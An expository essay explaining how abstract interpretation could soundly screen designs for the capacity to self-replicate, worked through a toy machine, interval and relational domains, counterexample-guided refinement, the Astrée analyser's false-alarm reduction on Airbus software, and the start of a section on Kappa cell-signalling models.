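# Sound static screening of designs for the capacity to self-replicate: abstract interpretation, over-approximation and their limits

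## What a sound screen for replication has to show

Static screening means checking a design from its description alone, before anyone builds or runs it. Software engineers do this routinely. For example, an analysis program reads the source code of a flight controller and either certifies that some class of error cannot happen or raises an alarm. The hazard here is replication, in which a system takes supplied inputs and produces working copies of itself. Computer worms and some networks of chemical reactions can do this, and in theory so can machines that build machines of their own kind.

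A screen is sound if it never clears a design that can replicate under the screen's model. This is hard to guarantee because most designs can behave in more ways than anyone could list, often infinitely many. The usual method is to replace the set of real behaviours with a larger but simpler set that contains it, called an over-approximation, and to show that nothing in the larger set amounts to replication. If the larger set includes replication but the real set does not, the screen raises a false alarm and rejects a harmless design.

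The standard theory of such approximations is abstract interpretation, which the French computer scientists Patrick Cousot and Radhia Cousot set out in 1977 for analysing programs. Cousot's short overview, *Abstract Interpretation*, describes it more broadly as a general theory for discrete dynamic systems, with program computations as an example. *Abstract Interpretation* (Cousot and Cousot, 2014) extends the description to the mathematical structures behind "complex or infinite systems". A workshop whose stock of parts changes one step at a time is also a discrete dynamic system, so the theory ought to carry over, although this is an inference. No published tool seems to apply abstract interpretation to screening physical designs for replication, and the machine below is invented for illustration.

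### A machine with five spare controllers

Call the machine M. It draws on an unlimited feedstock F and can do two things:

- print a body B: M + F → M + B
- assemble a new machine from a body and a controller C: M + B + C → 2M

The starting stock is one M and five C. M appears on both sides of the printing process because printing needs a machine but does not use it up. A list of item types and processes like this one is called a production network. The inputs that never run out are its food set, which here contains only F.

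Since F never runs out, the numbers of machines (m), bodies (b) and controllers (c) describe a state completely. The starting state is (m, b, c) = (1, 0, 5). Printing needs at least one machine and adds one to b. Assembly needs at least one of each, adds one to m, and subtracts one from both b and c.

This is simple enough to solve by hand. Five controllers allow five assemblies, so m can rise to at most six. Printing can go on forever, so the number of bodies has no limit. The reachable states are exactly the triples (m, b, 6 − m) with m between 1 and 6 and b any whole number from zero up. There are infinitely many, so screening can't work by listing every state, even for this toy example.

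### Three readings of "can replicate"

Whether M counts as a replicator depends on what the word requires.

On the *any-copy* reading, a design fails if even one more machine can ever appear. M fails at the second step, when it assembles the body it printed in the first. On the *unbounded-growth* reading, a design fails only if the number of machines has no upper limit. M passes because its limit is six.

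The *net-growth* reading comes from chemistry. It looks for a subsystem whose members can all increase together while the food set lasts. The tool for this is the stoichiometric matrix, a table of the net change in each item caused by one run of each process:

| | Print a body | Assemble |
|---|---|---|
| M | 0 | +1 |
| B | +1 | −1 |
| C | 0 | −1 |

Two printings and one assembly give one more M, one more B and one fewer C. If controllers are on the food list, machines and bodies can grow together, and the reading flags M. If controllers are not on the list, they are part of the stock that has to grow, and M passes because no process makes them. The verdict on the same design therefore depends entirely on whether controllers are assumed to be delivered.

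Chemists have made this reading precise. *Chemical Thermodynamics for Growing Systems* (2022) builds on two conditions for the matrix. It must be "productive", meaning that some mix of process runs increases every member at once, and "autonomous", meaning that each process uses up some member as well as making one. A matrix that meets both conditions, and stops meeting them as soon as anyone deletes a row or column, is an autocatalytic core, the smallest unit of self-amplifying production. (M cancels out of the printing column above, which hides its role. A chemist would write printing as two steps with an intermediate, so that the table keeps track of the machine.)

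The autonomy condition matters more than it may seem to, because productivity is easy to achieve. *Minimality in Reflexive and Stoichiometric Autocatalysis* (2026) includes a proof that any set of reactions that can build itself up from the food set already has essentially the productive property for its non-food molecules. An assembly line that turns feedstock into chairs would also have this property, even though the chairs play no part in making more chairs.

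The readings are related but not interchangeable. Unbounded growth implies that at least one copy appears, so a proof that no copy ever appears rules out both. The net-growth reading concerns capacity, and a subsystem may be able to grow but never start because it lacks a first seed item. Flagging such a subsystem errs on the side of caution. The count of Ms can also rise without limit when M copies nothing, if an outside factory makes Ms from feedstock without any M taking part.

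The literature on replicators has no settled definition either. Richard Dawkins's 1976 criteria, as *Ideas are Not Replicators but Minds Are* presents them, require copies that survive long enough to copy themselves, over generations, with little loss of fidelity, so one sterile copy would not qualify. M's copies are fertile, but the lineage dies out for lack of controllers. *Copying versus self-construction in cellular automata* (2026), which works with grids of cells that update by fixed rules, calls the current notion of self-replication "highly informal". It distinguishes a unit that only duplicates whatever description it receives from a full machine that takes the description of any machine X and produces both X and that description. Given its own description, the full machine reproduces, and the number of machines grows without bound. The paper proposes a definition that should include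 the full machine and exclude the bare duplicator, an "infection" automaton, and rules under which every pattern gets copied.

A screen for a hazard can be less exacting than that, because flagging a mere infection is a tolerable mistake. But the definition of self-replication must be fixed before screening starts. The rest of the example uses unbounded growth. M is harmless under that definition, so a good screen should clear it.

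### What a pass proves, and what a test proves

Cousot, in *Abstract Interpretation in a Nutshell*, pictures every possible execution as a curve over time and the erroneous states as a forbidden zone on the same graph. Verification means proving that no curve enters the zone. Under the any-copy reading, the zone is every state with two or more machines. Unbounded growth fits this picture slightly less neatly, because every state has a finite number of machines and so no single state is forbidden. The analysis must instead find a finite upper bound on the number of machines, however large, and prove that no reachable state exceeds it.

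An over-approximation covers every real curve and usually some that no execution follows. If the covered region stays out of the forbidden zone, the real curves do too, so a pass is a proof about the model. If the region overlaps the zone, the overlap may contain only curves that no execution follows, so an alarm proves nothing about replication. Cousot argues that every fully automatic method of this kind will raise some false alarms because the underlying questions are undecidable, meaning that no program can answer them for all programs.

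Testing errs in the opposite direction, because a test examines only some of the real behaviours and no invented ones. One run in which M assembles a second machine is enough to decide the any-copy question against M, but a thousand runs without a copy do not rule one out, because the next run might produce one. Bounded model checking examines every execution up to some fixed length, so, as Cousot objects, it can miss errors that occur later.

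Replicators that appear only late in a run are easy to construct. *Life at the Boundary of Chemical Kinetics and Program Execution* (2025) describes a toy machine language in which small programs interact and can transfer data from a program tape to a data tape. The rules ensure that replicators arise only as a consequence of earlier interactions, which involve an operation that the replicator itself does not use. An observer who stopped the run before those interactions would see no replication and might conclude that the rules do not allow it. An analysis that covered every behaviour the rules permit would have to include replication that appears late.

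The two approaches complement each other for this reason. Cousot's *Abstract Interpretation Based Formal Methods and Future Challenges* describes debugging as approximation "from below" and sound analysis as approximation "from above", with the true set of behaviours in between. A design that passes a sound screen needs no tests for replication within the model, but one that fails may still be worth testing.

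### The parts of abstract interpretation

The definitions are short, and M gives each of them something to refer to.

A *concrete state* is a full description of the system at one moment, here a triple (m, b, c). Let Φ be the function that takes a set of states and returns the starting state together with every state reachable in one step from a state in the set. Applying Φ repeatedly, beginning with the empty set, collects more and more reachable states. The set of all reachable states is the smallest set R for which Φ(R) = R, so a further step adds nothing. This set is called the least *fixed point* of Φ. For M it is the infinite set worked out above, and for most designs nobody can compute it.

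An *abstract domain* is a stock of simplified descriptions that a computer can store, ordered from more to less precise. Examples are "machines present, bodies absent" or "between one and three machines". Two maps connect descriptions with states. The *concretisation* map γ takes a description and returns all the states that fit it. The *abstraction* map α goes the other way, from a set of states to the most precise description that covers them. With intervals as the domain, α turns the machine counts {1, 3} into the interval [1, 3], and γ turns that interval back into {1, 2, 3}. The 2 is an extra, and it shows in miniature where false alarms come from. (Some domains lack a best description for some sets. No polygon is the tightest fit around a disc, for instance, since adding a corner always improves it. Analysts then make do with γ.)

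The analysis also needs an abstract version of the step function, Φ♯, which works on descriptions. The *soundness condition* is that an abstract step must cover every concrete step it stands for:

Φ(γ(a)) ⊆ γ(Φ♯(a)) for every description a.

When each state that fits the description a moves one step, every result must fit the description Φ♯(a). In principle, the best choice for Φ♯ is α ∘ Φ ∘ γ, which converts the description to states, moves them one step, and converts the results back to a description. Cousot notes that this specifies the abstract function without giving a way to compute it, so someone has to devise an algorithm for each domain.

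Suppose the analysis finds a description a for which Φ♯(a) is at least as precise as a, so another abstract step adds nothing new. By the soundness condition, Φ(γ(a)) lies inside γ(Φ♯(a)), which lies inside γ(a). The set γ(a) therefore contains the starting state, and no step leads out of it, so it contains every reachable state. Any property that holds throughout γ(a) is then an *invariant*, a statement true in every reachable state. The proof covers executions of any length without the computer having to follow any of them.

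The analysis reaches such a description using two operations. The *join* merges two descriptions into one that covers both. If one branch gives two machines and another gives four, the join is [2, 4]. *Widening* makes sequences settle that otherwise never would. *Automatic modular abstractions for template numerical constraints* (2009) gives the usual example, in which a widening operator may try [0, +∞) after the intervals [0, 1], [0, 2] and [0, 3]. This is a guess in the safe direction, and the check in the previous paragraph confirms it before the analysis stops.

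### Two domains that raise a false alarm

The simplest domain worth trying records, for each item, whether there is none, at least one, or possibly either. M starts with machines present, bodies absent and controllers present. After printing, bodies may be present. Assembly takes one body and one controller from piles of unknown size, so either may run out. The description is now "machines present, bodies possible, controllers possible". Neither process changes it further, so it is a fixed point. It fits every state with at least one machine, including states with a billion. The analysis therefore puts no limit on the number of machines, and the screen raises an alarm.

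The domain is crude, but it can clear some designs. If we remove the five controllers, they stay absent because no process makes any. Assembly therefore never becomes possible, and M remains the only machine. The present-or-absent analysis proves this in two steps without counting anything.

M does have five controllers, however, and counting seems to be what the case calls for. The interval domain keeps a lowest and highest value for each item. Suppose a description allows 1–3 machines, 0–3 bodies and 3–5 controllers. Assembly needs a body, so the analysis trims bodies to 1–3 and obtains 2–4 machines, 0–2 bodies and 2–4 controllers. It joins this result with the outcome of printing and with the description it began from. Carried out from the start, the rounds run as follows:

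| Round | Machines | Bodies | Controllers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| 1 | 1 | 0–1 | 5 |
| 2 | 1–2 | 0–2 | 4–5 |
| 3 | 1–3 | 0–3 | 3–5 |
| 6 | 1–6 | 0–6 | 0–5 |
| 7 | 1–7 | 0–7 | 0–5 |
| After widening | 1 or more | 0 or more | 0–5 |

Widening ends the calculation at "one or more machines", and the screen raises an alarm again. Round 7 is already wrong even without widening. The description at round 6 is accurate for each item taken separately: there can be six machines, and there can be five controllers. But it also admits the state with six machines *and* five controllers, which no execution reaches, and from that state one more assembly would produce a seventh machine. *Automatic modular abstractions for template numerical constraints* lists several ways to soften a widening, such as delaying it or stopping it at chosen thresholds. None of them can help here, because even without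 widening, the sequence passes six and never settles.

The correct range, 1–6 machines, is itself an interval, so the domain can express the upper limit, but it cannot prove it. A proof needs a description that no step leads out of, and some step leads out of the box with 1–6 machines and 0–5 controllers. Cousot calls domains like these non-relational because they approximate each quantity separately and drop any connection between quantities.

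### Refining after an alarm

The interval analysis's alarm comes with a path that alternates printing and assembly until the number of machines passes any proposed ceiling. The path is easy to replay in the model, where five rounds lead to the state (6, 0, 0). The sixth printing succeeds and gives (6, 1, 0), but the sixth assembly fails because no controller is left. The path is therefore a *spurious counterexample*, which means it exists in the abstraction but not in the model.

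Counterexample-guided abstraction refinement (CEGAR) turns this kind of check into a loop. Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues automated it for hardware and software designs with finitely many states in *Counterexample-Guided Abstraction Refinement*. Their procedure builds a coarse abstract model and checks the property there. If the property holds in the model, it also holds in the real design. If it fails, the checker returns a counterexample, and the procedure tries to replay it in the real design. If the replay succeeds, the procedure reports a real error to the user. Otherwise, it finds the shortest opening stretch of the counterexample that matches no real execution, splits the last abstract state in that stretch into finer ones, and starts again.

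Their small example is a traffic light that goes from red to green to yellow and back to red. The abstraction merges green and yellow into one state, "go". Because green leads to yellow, "go" can lead back to itself, and the abstract light can stay there forever. The property "the light always turns red again" therefore fails in the abstraction, although it holds for the real light. Separating green from yellow removes the spurious path.

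Clarke and colleagues applied the method to a Fujitsu chip design with about 500 latches and 10,000 lines of code, which two existing model checkers had failed to verify. Their program abstracted 144 variables, refined the model three times, and found a subtle error.

M can go through the same loop. The replay failed because the abstraction allowed an assembly with no controllers left, so the first repair is to separate states with zero controllers from the rest. This is not enough, because "one or more controllers" can still lead to "one or more controllers" indefinitely. The next counterexample leads to a split between one and two, and further rounds continue until the analysis treats each number of controllers from zero to five as a separate case. With five controllers left there is exactly one machine, with four there are exactly two, and with none there are six and no way to assemble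 more. The analysis therefore no longer raises the alarm, and it proves the ceiling of six machines.

This took six cases, and with five million controllers it would take five million and one. A powerset domain allows such case distinctions because each description in it is a set of alternatives. Manevich, Field and colleagues (2016) extended CEGAR to such domains in *Abstract Counterexample-based Refinement for Powerset Domains*, and they stress that there are often several ways to remove the same spurious counterexample. Choosing well is hard even in simpler settings. Clarke and colleagues proved that finding the coarsest split that removes a given counterexample is NP-hard (no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case), so they used a fast method that gives good enough splits. Their guarantee that the loop ends in a proof or a real counterexample also requires every variable to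 have a finite range, and M's pile of bodies does not have one.

### The relation M + C = 6

A better repair tracks the relation between the number of machines, m, and the number of controllers, c, which intervals discard. Printing a body changes neither number, and assembly adds one machine and removes one controller, so no step changes m + c. The sum starts at 1 + 5, so it is 6 in every reachable state, and since c cannot fall below zero, m cannot rise above 6. The proof is just as short for five million controllers, and it shows that, for any starting numbers, this design never has more machines than the total number of machines and controllers it started with.

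Relational domains exist to store facts of this sort. The octagon domain, which Cousot describes, holds constraints on pairs of quantities of the form ±x ± y ≤ k, with k a constant, and m + c = 6 is two of them: m + c ≤ 6 and −m − c ≤ −6. Nobody has to supply the equation, either. Cousot and Halbwachs (1978), in *Automatic discovery of linear restraints among variables of a program*, gave a method for deriving linear relations by abstract interpretation, and *Delay analysis in synchronous programs*, which applies it to programs that measure time by counting, reports particularly precise results on counters. M's model consists of nothing but counters. After one assembly the analysis has seen the pairs (1, 5) and (2, 4). Their join keeps m + c = 6 alongside the bounds on each count. Widening then drops the bounds that keep moving and leaves the equation, which never moved. (Specialists on Petri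 nets, a standard notation for such part-counting models, look for the same totals through a state equation, and for sets of items that cannot refill once empty, which they call siphons. M's controllers are one.)

More precise analysis takes more computing time. *Evaluating Design Tradeoffs in Numeric Static Analysis for Java* (2018) compares intervals with convex polyhedra, which can represent arbitrary linear inequalities. The time for interval operations grows in proportion to the number of quantities, while the time for polyhedra operations grows exponentially. Both can easily handle three counts, but polyhedra would be too slow for a factory with ten thousand part types, so an analyst would have to decide in advance which parts to track together.

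Adding precision of one kind may also fail to remove a false alarm. Cousot gives the example of a program that divides by X + 1 − Y. The values that actually occur never make the divisor zero, but intervals, octagons and polyhedra all fill in the gaps between those values and so include some that do. A domain that records remainders after division proves the program safe. Each domain can prove some properties that another cannot, and an alarm does not show which domain would have avoided it. M looks easy because anyone who studies the two processes briefly can see the useful relation. Cousot and Cousot (2000) state that, in general, finding the appropriate abstraction is as difficult as doing the proof.

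### A third process, and what happens when nobody lists it

Now suppose the print head can make controllers as well as bodies, which adds a process:

M + F → M + C

Printing a body, printing a controller and assembling them takes the state from (1, 0, 5) to (2, 0, 5). The new state has at least as much of everything as the old one, so the same three steps can be repeated indefinitely, and the number of machines really can grow without limit. If all the machines work in parallel, the population can double with every round of three steps. The verdict is the same under the net-growth reading with only F on the food list, because printing each part twice and assembling once leaves one more machine, one more body and one more controller.

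The relational analysis correctly raises an alarm. Printing a controller increases m + c from six to seven, so the equation is no longer an invariant and the analysis finds no upper bound. The alarm's path can be replayed in the model for any number of rounds. The present-or-absent analysis also raises an alarm, but its final description is "machines present, bodies possible, controllers possible", the same as for the harmless machine, so it cannot distinguish the two designs. An analyst used to dismissing that alarm as a known false one would dismiss it here too.

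The more serious failure can occur even when the analyst is careful. Suppose the print head has this ability but the specification omits it, perhaps because the designers meant it to print only bodies and nobody tried anything else. The screen analyzes the original two processes, derives m + c = 6, and clears the design with a limit of six machines. Each step of the proof is correct, and the screen is still sound in the sense defined at the outset, because the model contains no way to exceed six. The real machine, however, can make enough copies to fill the building. Cousot's *Nutshell* acknowledges in a footnote that a property may be true of the model but false of the system the model is supposed to describe.

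Refinement cannot repair this, because the loop compares the abstraction with the model, and both lack the third process. A better domain would still prove the wrong ceiling, though faster. Testing has an advantage here because a trial of a physical prototype exercises the real print head, whatever the documentation lists, but the trial would reveal the omission only if it happened to call for a controller. Small changes in the rules can also have the opposite effect. In a second version of the toy language in *Life at the Boundary of Chemical Kinetics and Program Execution*, a small change that leaves the replicator itself untouched makes replicators nearly ineffective. A verdict about replication depends on the complete list of processes, including those that look irrelevant, so incomplete models of the world are also a policy problem for proposals to verify AI-generated designs before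 anyone builds them.

Over-approximation suggests a partial remedy, though this is again an inference from the method, since no such screening practice seems to exist. The modeller can over-approximate the list of processes itself, by assuming that a print head can make every part in the design unless there is evidence that it cannot. The original two-process machine would then raise an alarm, which would stand until somebody showed why its head cannot print a controller.

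## Flight-control software: removing false alarms by choosing better abstractions

Assuming the worst about a print head makes a screen safer but also makes it reject more harmless designs. Astrée, an analyser for C programs, provides the best record of how far patient work can reduce such false alarms. A group at the École Normale Supérieure in Paris began building it in November 2001. Astrée looks for run-time errors, such as dividing by zero, reading past the end of an array, or producing a number too large for its storage. The proof has the same structure as the one for machine M, although it does not concern replication.

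The developers aimed for no false alarms because each one takes up an engineer's time. In *A Static Analyzer for Large Safety-Critical Software*, Blanchet, Mauborgne and colleagues (2003) estimate that a false-alarm rate of 5% on a few hundred thousand lines would require several person-years of manual proof. According to École Normale Supérieure's *The Astrée Static Analyzer*, general-purpose tools typically raise false alarms on 10% to 20% of a program's basic operations.

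### The Airbus programs

The main program in the 2003 paper has 132,000 lines of C and about 10,000 global variables. It runs in an endless loop that reads inputs, computes, writes outputs and waits for the next clock tick. The original analyser relied mostly on intervals and raised 1,200 false alarms. The refined analyser raised 11, or 3 on some versions of the program, and took 1 hour 40 minutes and 550 MB of memory. In November 2003, according to École Normale Supérieure, Astrée proved that the primary flight-control software of the Airbus A340, also 132,000 lines, had no run-time errors, and it raised no false alarms. Airbus was using Astrée on the A380's flight-control code by the end of 2004, a few months before the aircraft first flew.

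Each refinement started from an alarm, which someone traced back through the computation to where the analysis had lost precision. Sometimes the domain could express the necessary fact, but the analysis had failed to derive it. Otherwise, a specialist had to design a new domain that could express it. One repair often removed dozens or even hundreds of alarms, because imprecision early in a program spreads to everything that depends on it.

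The 2003 paper gives a single total for all its changes. Later papers measured individual improvements by running the analyser with and without them. Feret (2005), in *Numerical Abstract Domains for Digital Filters*, did this for filter domains, and *Symbolic Methods to Enhance the Precision of Numerical Abstract Domains* did it for algebraic simplification. Without simplification, plain interval analysis treats the two Xs in 3X − X as unrelated and computes a wider range than it would for 2X. Delmas and Souyris, in *Astrée*, describe clearing the alarms on a 200,000-line control program at Airbus.

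| Lines of C | Change | Alarms before | Alarms after | Running time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 132,000 | All refinements up to 2003 | 1,200 | 11 | 1 h 40 min after | Blanchet and colleagues |
| 70,000 | Filter domains | 574 | 0 | 1 h 02 min → 47 min | Feret |
| 216,000 | Filter domains | 207 | 0 | 8 h 23 min → 4 h 08 min | Feret |
| 379,000 | Filter domains | 790 | 0 | 11 h 34 min → 10 h 14 min | Feret |
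| 70,000 | Algebraic simplification | 391 | 0 | 2 h 40 min → 1 h 16 min | *Symbolic Methods* |
| 226,000 | Algebraic simplification | 141 | 1 | 11 h 16 min → 6 h 36 min | *Symbolic Methods* |
| 400,000 | Algebraic simplification | 282 | 0 | 22 h 09 min → 13 h 52 min | *Symbolic Methods* |
| 200,000 | Less frequent widening | 467 | 327 | about 6 h per run | Delmas and Souyris |
| 200,000 | Partitioning | 327 | 11 | about 6 h per run | Delmas and Souyris |

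Only the two Airbus steps in the bottom rows form a sequence. No single improvement was enough, since removing either the filter domains or the simplification brought back hundreds of alarms.

A more precise domain makes every step of the analysis slower, but it can reduce the number of steps. On the 70,000-line program, simplification cut the number of rounds before the analysis settled from 141 to 44, because there were fewer spurious states to explore. The total running time doesn't always fall, however. A simpler version of the filter domains removed all 790 alarms from the largest program in Feret's test but raised the running time to more than 30 hours, and only the fuller version brought it down again. Memory use for finished analyses stayed modest. *The ASTRÉE Analyzer* (Cousot, Cousot and colleagues, 2005) reports 2.2 GB for 400,000 lines.

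### Octagons: a relation that intervals lose

Cousot and colleagues give a small example of what intervals miss. A rate limiter moves an output Y towards a target X by at most D per tick, where X lies between −128 and 128 and D lies between 0 and 16. On each tick, the program stores the previous output as S and the gap X − S as R. If R is at least D, Y becomes S + D. If R is at most −D, Y becomes S − D. Otherwise, Y becomes X.

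Suppose the previous output was 120 and D is 16. The program adds 16 only if the gap is at least 16, which would require a target of at least 136. No target is that high, so the output never passes 128.

Intervals cannot show this because they bound S and R separately, with S at most 128 and R at most 256. They therefore allow a state with S = 128 and R = 16, even though R + S equals X, which would have to be 144. From that state the program would set Y to 144. The next pass gives 160, the one after gives 176, and the bound keeps growing. M failed in the same way when intervals allowed six machines alongside five controllers.

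An octagon cannot represent the equation R = X − S, which involves three variables, but it can represent the consequence that R + S lies between −128 and 128. Whenever the program adds D, R is at least zero, so S is at most 128 and Y is at most 144. The same argument works on every later pass, so the bound holds. Astrée reports a range of −261 to 261 because its widening jumps to the next preset threshold. This is about twice the true range, but it is still narrow enough to prove that no overflow occurs.

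The time for octagon operations grows with the cube of the number of variables, so a single octagon over 10,000 variables was infeasible. Blanchet and colleagues had the analyser group variables that appear in the same small block of code. On the 132,000-line program, this gave 2,600 groups of about four variables, only 400 of which improved the result. The team could run the full analysis overnight and use only the helpful groups the next day. This is safe because leaving out a relation can only make the description looser.

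### Ellipsoids for digital filters

Flight-control programs contain many digital filters, which smooth a signal by combining each new input with earlier outputs. In one of Feret's examples, the new output is 1.5 times the previous output, minus 0.7 times the output before that, plus an input between −1 and 1.

If intervals bound the last two outputs by ±10, the worst case for the next output is 15 + 7 + 1 = 23, and for the one after that, 34.5 + 7 + 1 = 42.5. The bound grows forever, although the real outputs stay small. Octagons also fail, as we can see by plotting each pair of successive outputs as a point. Every step rotates the set of possible points and shrinks it slightly, and some corner of the octagon always ends up outside the old outline.

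An ellipse has no corners, and one with the right tilt contains its own image after each step. If X is the latest output and Y the previous one, the right ellipse here is

X² − 1.5XY + 0.7Y² ≤ K.

Feret's theorem shows that no step leaves this region provided K is at least (1 / (1 − √0.7))², or about 37.5. With K at that value, the output can never exceed about 13.8 in size. (This is the calculation in exact arithmetic. The real domain adds an allowance for rounding.)

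Counterexample-guided refinement uses spurious paths to improve an abstraction, but Cousot and colleagues argue that no finite series of such paths would lead the analyser to ellipses, let alone to the data structures and algorithms for computing with them. Giving the analyser the correct bounds doesn't work either, because a step can lead out of the box with those bounds, just as one led out of the box with 1–6 machines. The ellipse had to come from someone who knew about filters. Roux, Jobredeaux and colleagues later extended the idea to a broader class of controllers in *A Generic Ellipsoid Abstract Domain for Linear Time Invariant Systems*.

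### Partitioning: keeping the cases apart

The Airbus engineers removed most of their alarms without a new abstract domain. Many of the alarms came from a function that looks up neighbouring entries in a table and divides by the difference between them. In an invented table with entries 0, 2 and 5, neighbouring entries differ by 2 and 3, so the division is safe. But if the analysis merges all positions in the table, it places the lower entry in [0, 2] and the upper one in [2, 5], and reports a possible division by zero because both could be 2.

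Trace partitioning analyses each position separately, finds a difference of 2 in one case and 3 in the other, and merges the results only after the division. Mauborgne and Rival's *Trace Partitioning in Abstract Interpretation Based Static Analyzers* gives automatic procedures for choosing such partitions, but here the engineers inserted the instructions by hand. Alarms fell from 327 to 11. As with splitting M's controllers into six cases, the number of cases can grow very quickly. For a related domain that tracks combinations of true-or-false variables, Blanchet and colleagues found that groups of up to 36 variables made the analysis far too slow, so they limited each group to three.

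Some of the last 11 alarms were real. One concerned a division by the sum of two inputs, and nothing in the specification prevented both from being zero. Souyris and Delmas, in *Experimental Assessment of Astrée on Safety-Critical Avionics Software*, describe another, an integer conversion whose result the C standard leaves to each compiler. Both would have been easy to miss among hundreds of false alarms.

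### When a domain loses nothing

Roberto Giacobazzi and co-authors developed a theory of when an abstraction avoids such losses. With α and γ as before, and f a step of the system, a domain is *complete* for f if

α(f(X)) = α(f(γ(α(X)))) for every set of states X.

The left side takes the step with the real states and then describes the result. The right side first replaces the real states with everything that fits their description, then does the same. If the two sides always agree, losing that detail early does not change the result. When every step is complete and the domain can express the safe region exactly, an analysis that needs no widening raises no false alarms. The condition on the safe region is needed because a domain whose only description is "anything at all" is complete for every step but cannot rule out any state.

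Intervals are not complete for M's assembly step. One assembly from the states M can reach gives 2–6 machines. The interval description of those states also includes an unreachable state with six machines and five controllers, so one assembly from that description gives 2–7 machines.

Completeness usually fails because the equation has to hold for every set X. For example, a program that keeps only the cases where x = 0 keeps nothing from the set {−1, 1}, but the interval [−1, 1] contains 0, so the analysis returns 0. For {−1, 0, 1}, both sides of the equation give exactly 0. Intervals are therefore *locally* complete for this test on the second set but not on the first. *Model Checking as Program Verification by Abstract Interpretation (Extended Version)* (2025) notes that most domains are not globally complete for program analysis, but that avoiding false alarms requires only local completeness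 on the states an execution passes through.

Checking the local property can take fairly little computation. If the property holds for a small set, it also holds for any larger set with the same description, so a check that succeeds on the values −1, 0 and 1 covers every set that contains them and stays between −1 and 1. Local completeness logic uses this by tracking some states that the program certainly reaches, together with a description that covers all the states it can reach. If both have the same abstraction and the domain can express the safe region, any alarm is real. Where a step is incomplete, the paper suggests abstract interpretation repair, which adds the missing detail to the domain.

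*Elusive but Coverable* (2026) proves that the local and global versions of the question sit at the same level in the standard ranking of undecidable problems, so restricting attention to particular states doesn't make the question easier in general. It also characterises program transformations that remove local incompleteness without changing the domain. A machine designer might be able to change a design in the same way, although this is an inference from the software case. For example, M cannot exceed six machines, so an interlock that blocks assembly once six exist would never trigger, but including it in the model could let plain intervals prove the limit.

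### Would this work for a stream of varied designs?

A proprietary tool generated most of the Airbus code from control engineers' diagrams, so the same patterns kept recurring and each repair helped in many places. Outside that family of programs, precision drops. *Static Analysis of Run-Time Errors in Embedded Real-Time Parallel C Programs* (2012) says that Astrée accepts a large class of C programs but "cannot analyze most of them precisely and efficiently". Extending it to space software took limited effort. Concurrent software, in which several tasks run at once, proved much harder. *INS*, a project page from the French research agency ANR, says that after four years a successor could analyse a 1.6-million-line Airbus program, but with many alarms. A replication screen that received a gripper one week and a chemical reactor the next would face a new family almost every time and could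 rarely reuse earlier repairs.

The coding style also helped. The C programs that Astrée analyzes allocate no memory while running and use no unbounded recursion, so the list of variables is fixed before the program starts. Replication, however, creates new objects. A production network can still have a fixed list of variables if its variables are the counts of each type of item. This requires knowing the types in advance, so it doesn't work for a machine that can make parts to new patterns.

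The engineers also supplied facts about the aircraft. A configuration file gives the range of every sensor and the maximum number of clock ticks, which was 3.6 million for the 200,000-line program, or ten hours if a tick lasts 10 milliseconds. Astrée relies on this limit to show that event counters cannot overflow, so the proof holds only for runs up to that length. For a replication screen, the corresponding facts would be the food set and the operating life. A designer may know much less about what a machine will find in its surroundings than aircraft engineers know about their sensors, and assuming a generous supply as a precaution brings the false alarms back.

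Users had to study every alarm, because one alarm can hide another. After Astrée warns that an instruction might write outside an array, it analyses only the cases in which the write stays inside it. If the write does go outside, it could set another variable to zero, and a later division by that variable would fail without any warning. The Airbus engineers were not specialists in abstract interpretation, but Souyris and Delmas say that users need to understand its principles. Sometimes the engineers could not fix the problem themselves. One widely used function made the computed ranges grow about 200-fold, and Astrée's developers had to add a new widening option. They also had to change the tool for a data-formatting program at the edge of the family of programs Astrée was designed for. Delmas and Souyris warn that any change to a program may make the analysis too imprecise again, and conclude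 that such a tool requires a one-to-one relationship between supplier and customer.

Astrée's developers also had the advantage of tuning it on a program that had run for ten years without a run-time error, so they could presume that each alarm was false and look for the weakness in the analysis that caused it. A new design has no such record, and presuming that its alarms are false could lead someone to dismiss a real path to replication.

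### Why many analysers give up soundness

Some uses of static analysis can tolerate false alarms. Blanchet and colleagues note that compilers accept a failure rate of 5% to 15% when removing unnecessary run-time checks, since any check the compiler cannot remove stays in the program. In verification, however, an unresolved alarm leaves the proof incomplete. Before tools became precise enough, engineers often fixed only the definite errors and ignored the other alarms because inspecting them took too long, so even a sound analysis did not prove the program free of errors.

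Many tools therefore drop the guarantee. École Normale Supérieure describes analysers that check for only some kinds of error, or only the most probable ones, and calls this static testing rather than verification. It is a sensible choice for a team that wants to find as many bugs as possible in a short time. Other tools lose soundness by treating the computer's rounded numbers as exact. The same page gives a short program that computes (x + 1) − (x − 1) for a large x. Ordinary algebra gives 2, but the program prints 134217728 because one intermediate result rounds up and the other rounds down.

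A replication screen that reported only probable routes to a copy would raise few alarms, and its users would be happier with it. But it would also discard improbable routes, including one that depends on using a print head in a way nobody had tried.

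## Cell-signalling models: bounding which molecules can form

The analyses of machine M counted items of each type, which requires a list of the types. For the proteins that carry signals inside a cell, this list can be too long to write out, because the proteins attach to one another in so many combinations. Researchers in France and the United States built an abstract interpretation for this problem. It computes a finite description that covers every molecule a model can produce, even when there are infinitely many, so it can prove that a particular molecule never forms in the model.

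### Rules that stand for many reactions

The models are written in Kappa, a language whose basic objects are *agents*, usually proteins. Each agent has named sites. A site may be free or bound to a site on another agent, and may also have an internal state, such as whether it carries a phosphate group. Agents joined by bonds form a *complex*.

A Kappa rule gives a condition and a change. The following one comes from a model of epidermal growth factor (EGF), a signal that reaches the cell from outside, and its receptor, EGFR:

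EGF(r), EGFR(l) → EGF(r!1), EGFR(l!1)

Site r of an EGF joins site l of a receptor, and the two copies of "!1" mark the ends of the new bond. The receptor's other sites don't appear in the rule, so it applies whatever state they are in. Feret gives two more rules from the same model in *Reachability Analysis of Biological Signalling Pathways by Abstract Interpretation*. Two receptors that each hold an EGF can pair up, and one receptor in such a pair can then cause the other to gain a phosphate.

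A single rule can cover many reactions. In an invented example, a receptor has ten sites that may each carry a phosphate, plus one site for pairing with another receptor. Ten rules add a phosphate to a paired receptor, ten remove one, and two more make and break pairs. These 22 rules produce 2¹⁰ = 1,024 kinds of single receptor and 524,800 kinds of pair. The rule that adds a phosphate at site 1 covers 524,288 separate reactions, since the other nine sites can be in 512 states and the partner in 1,024. An eleventh phosphate site would roughly quadruple the number of complexes. If receptors could also link into chains of any length, the number of possible complexes would be unlimited.

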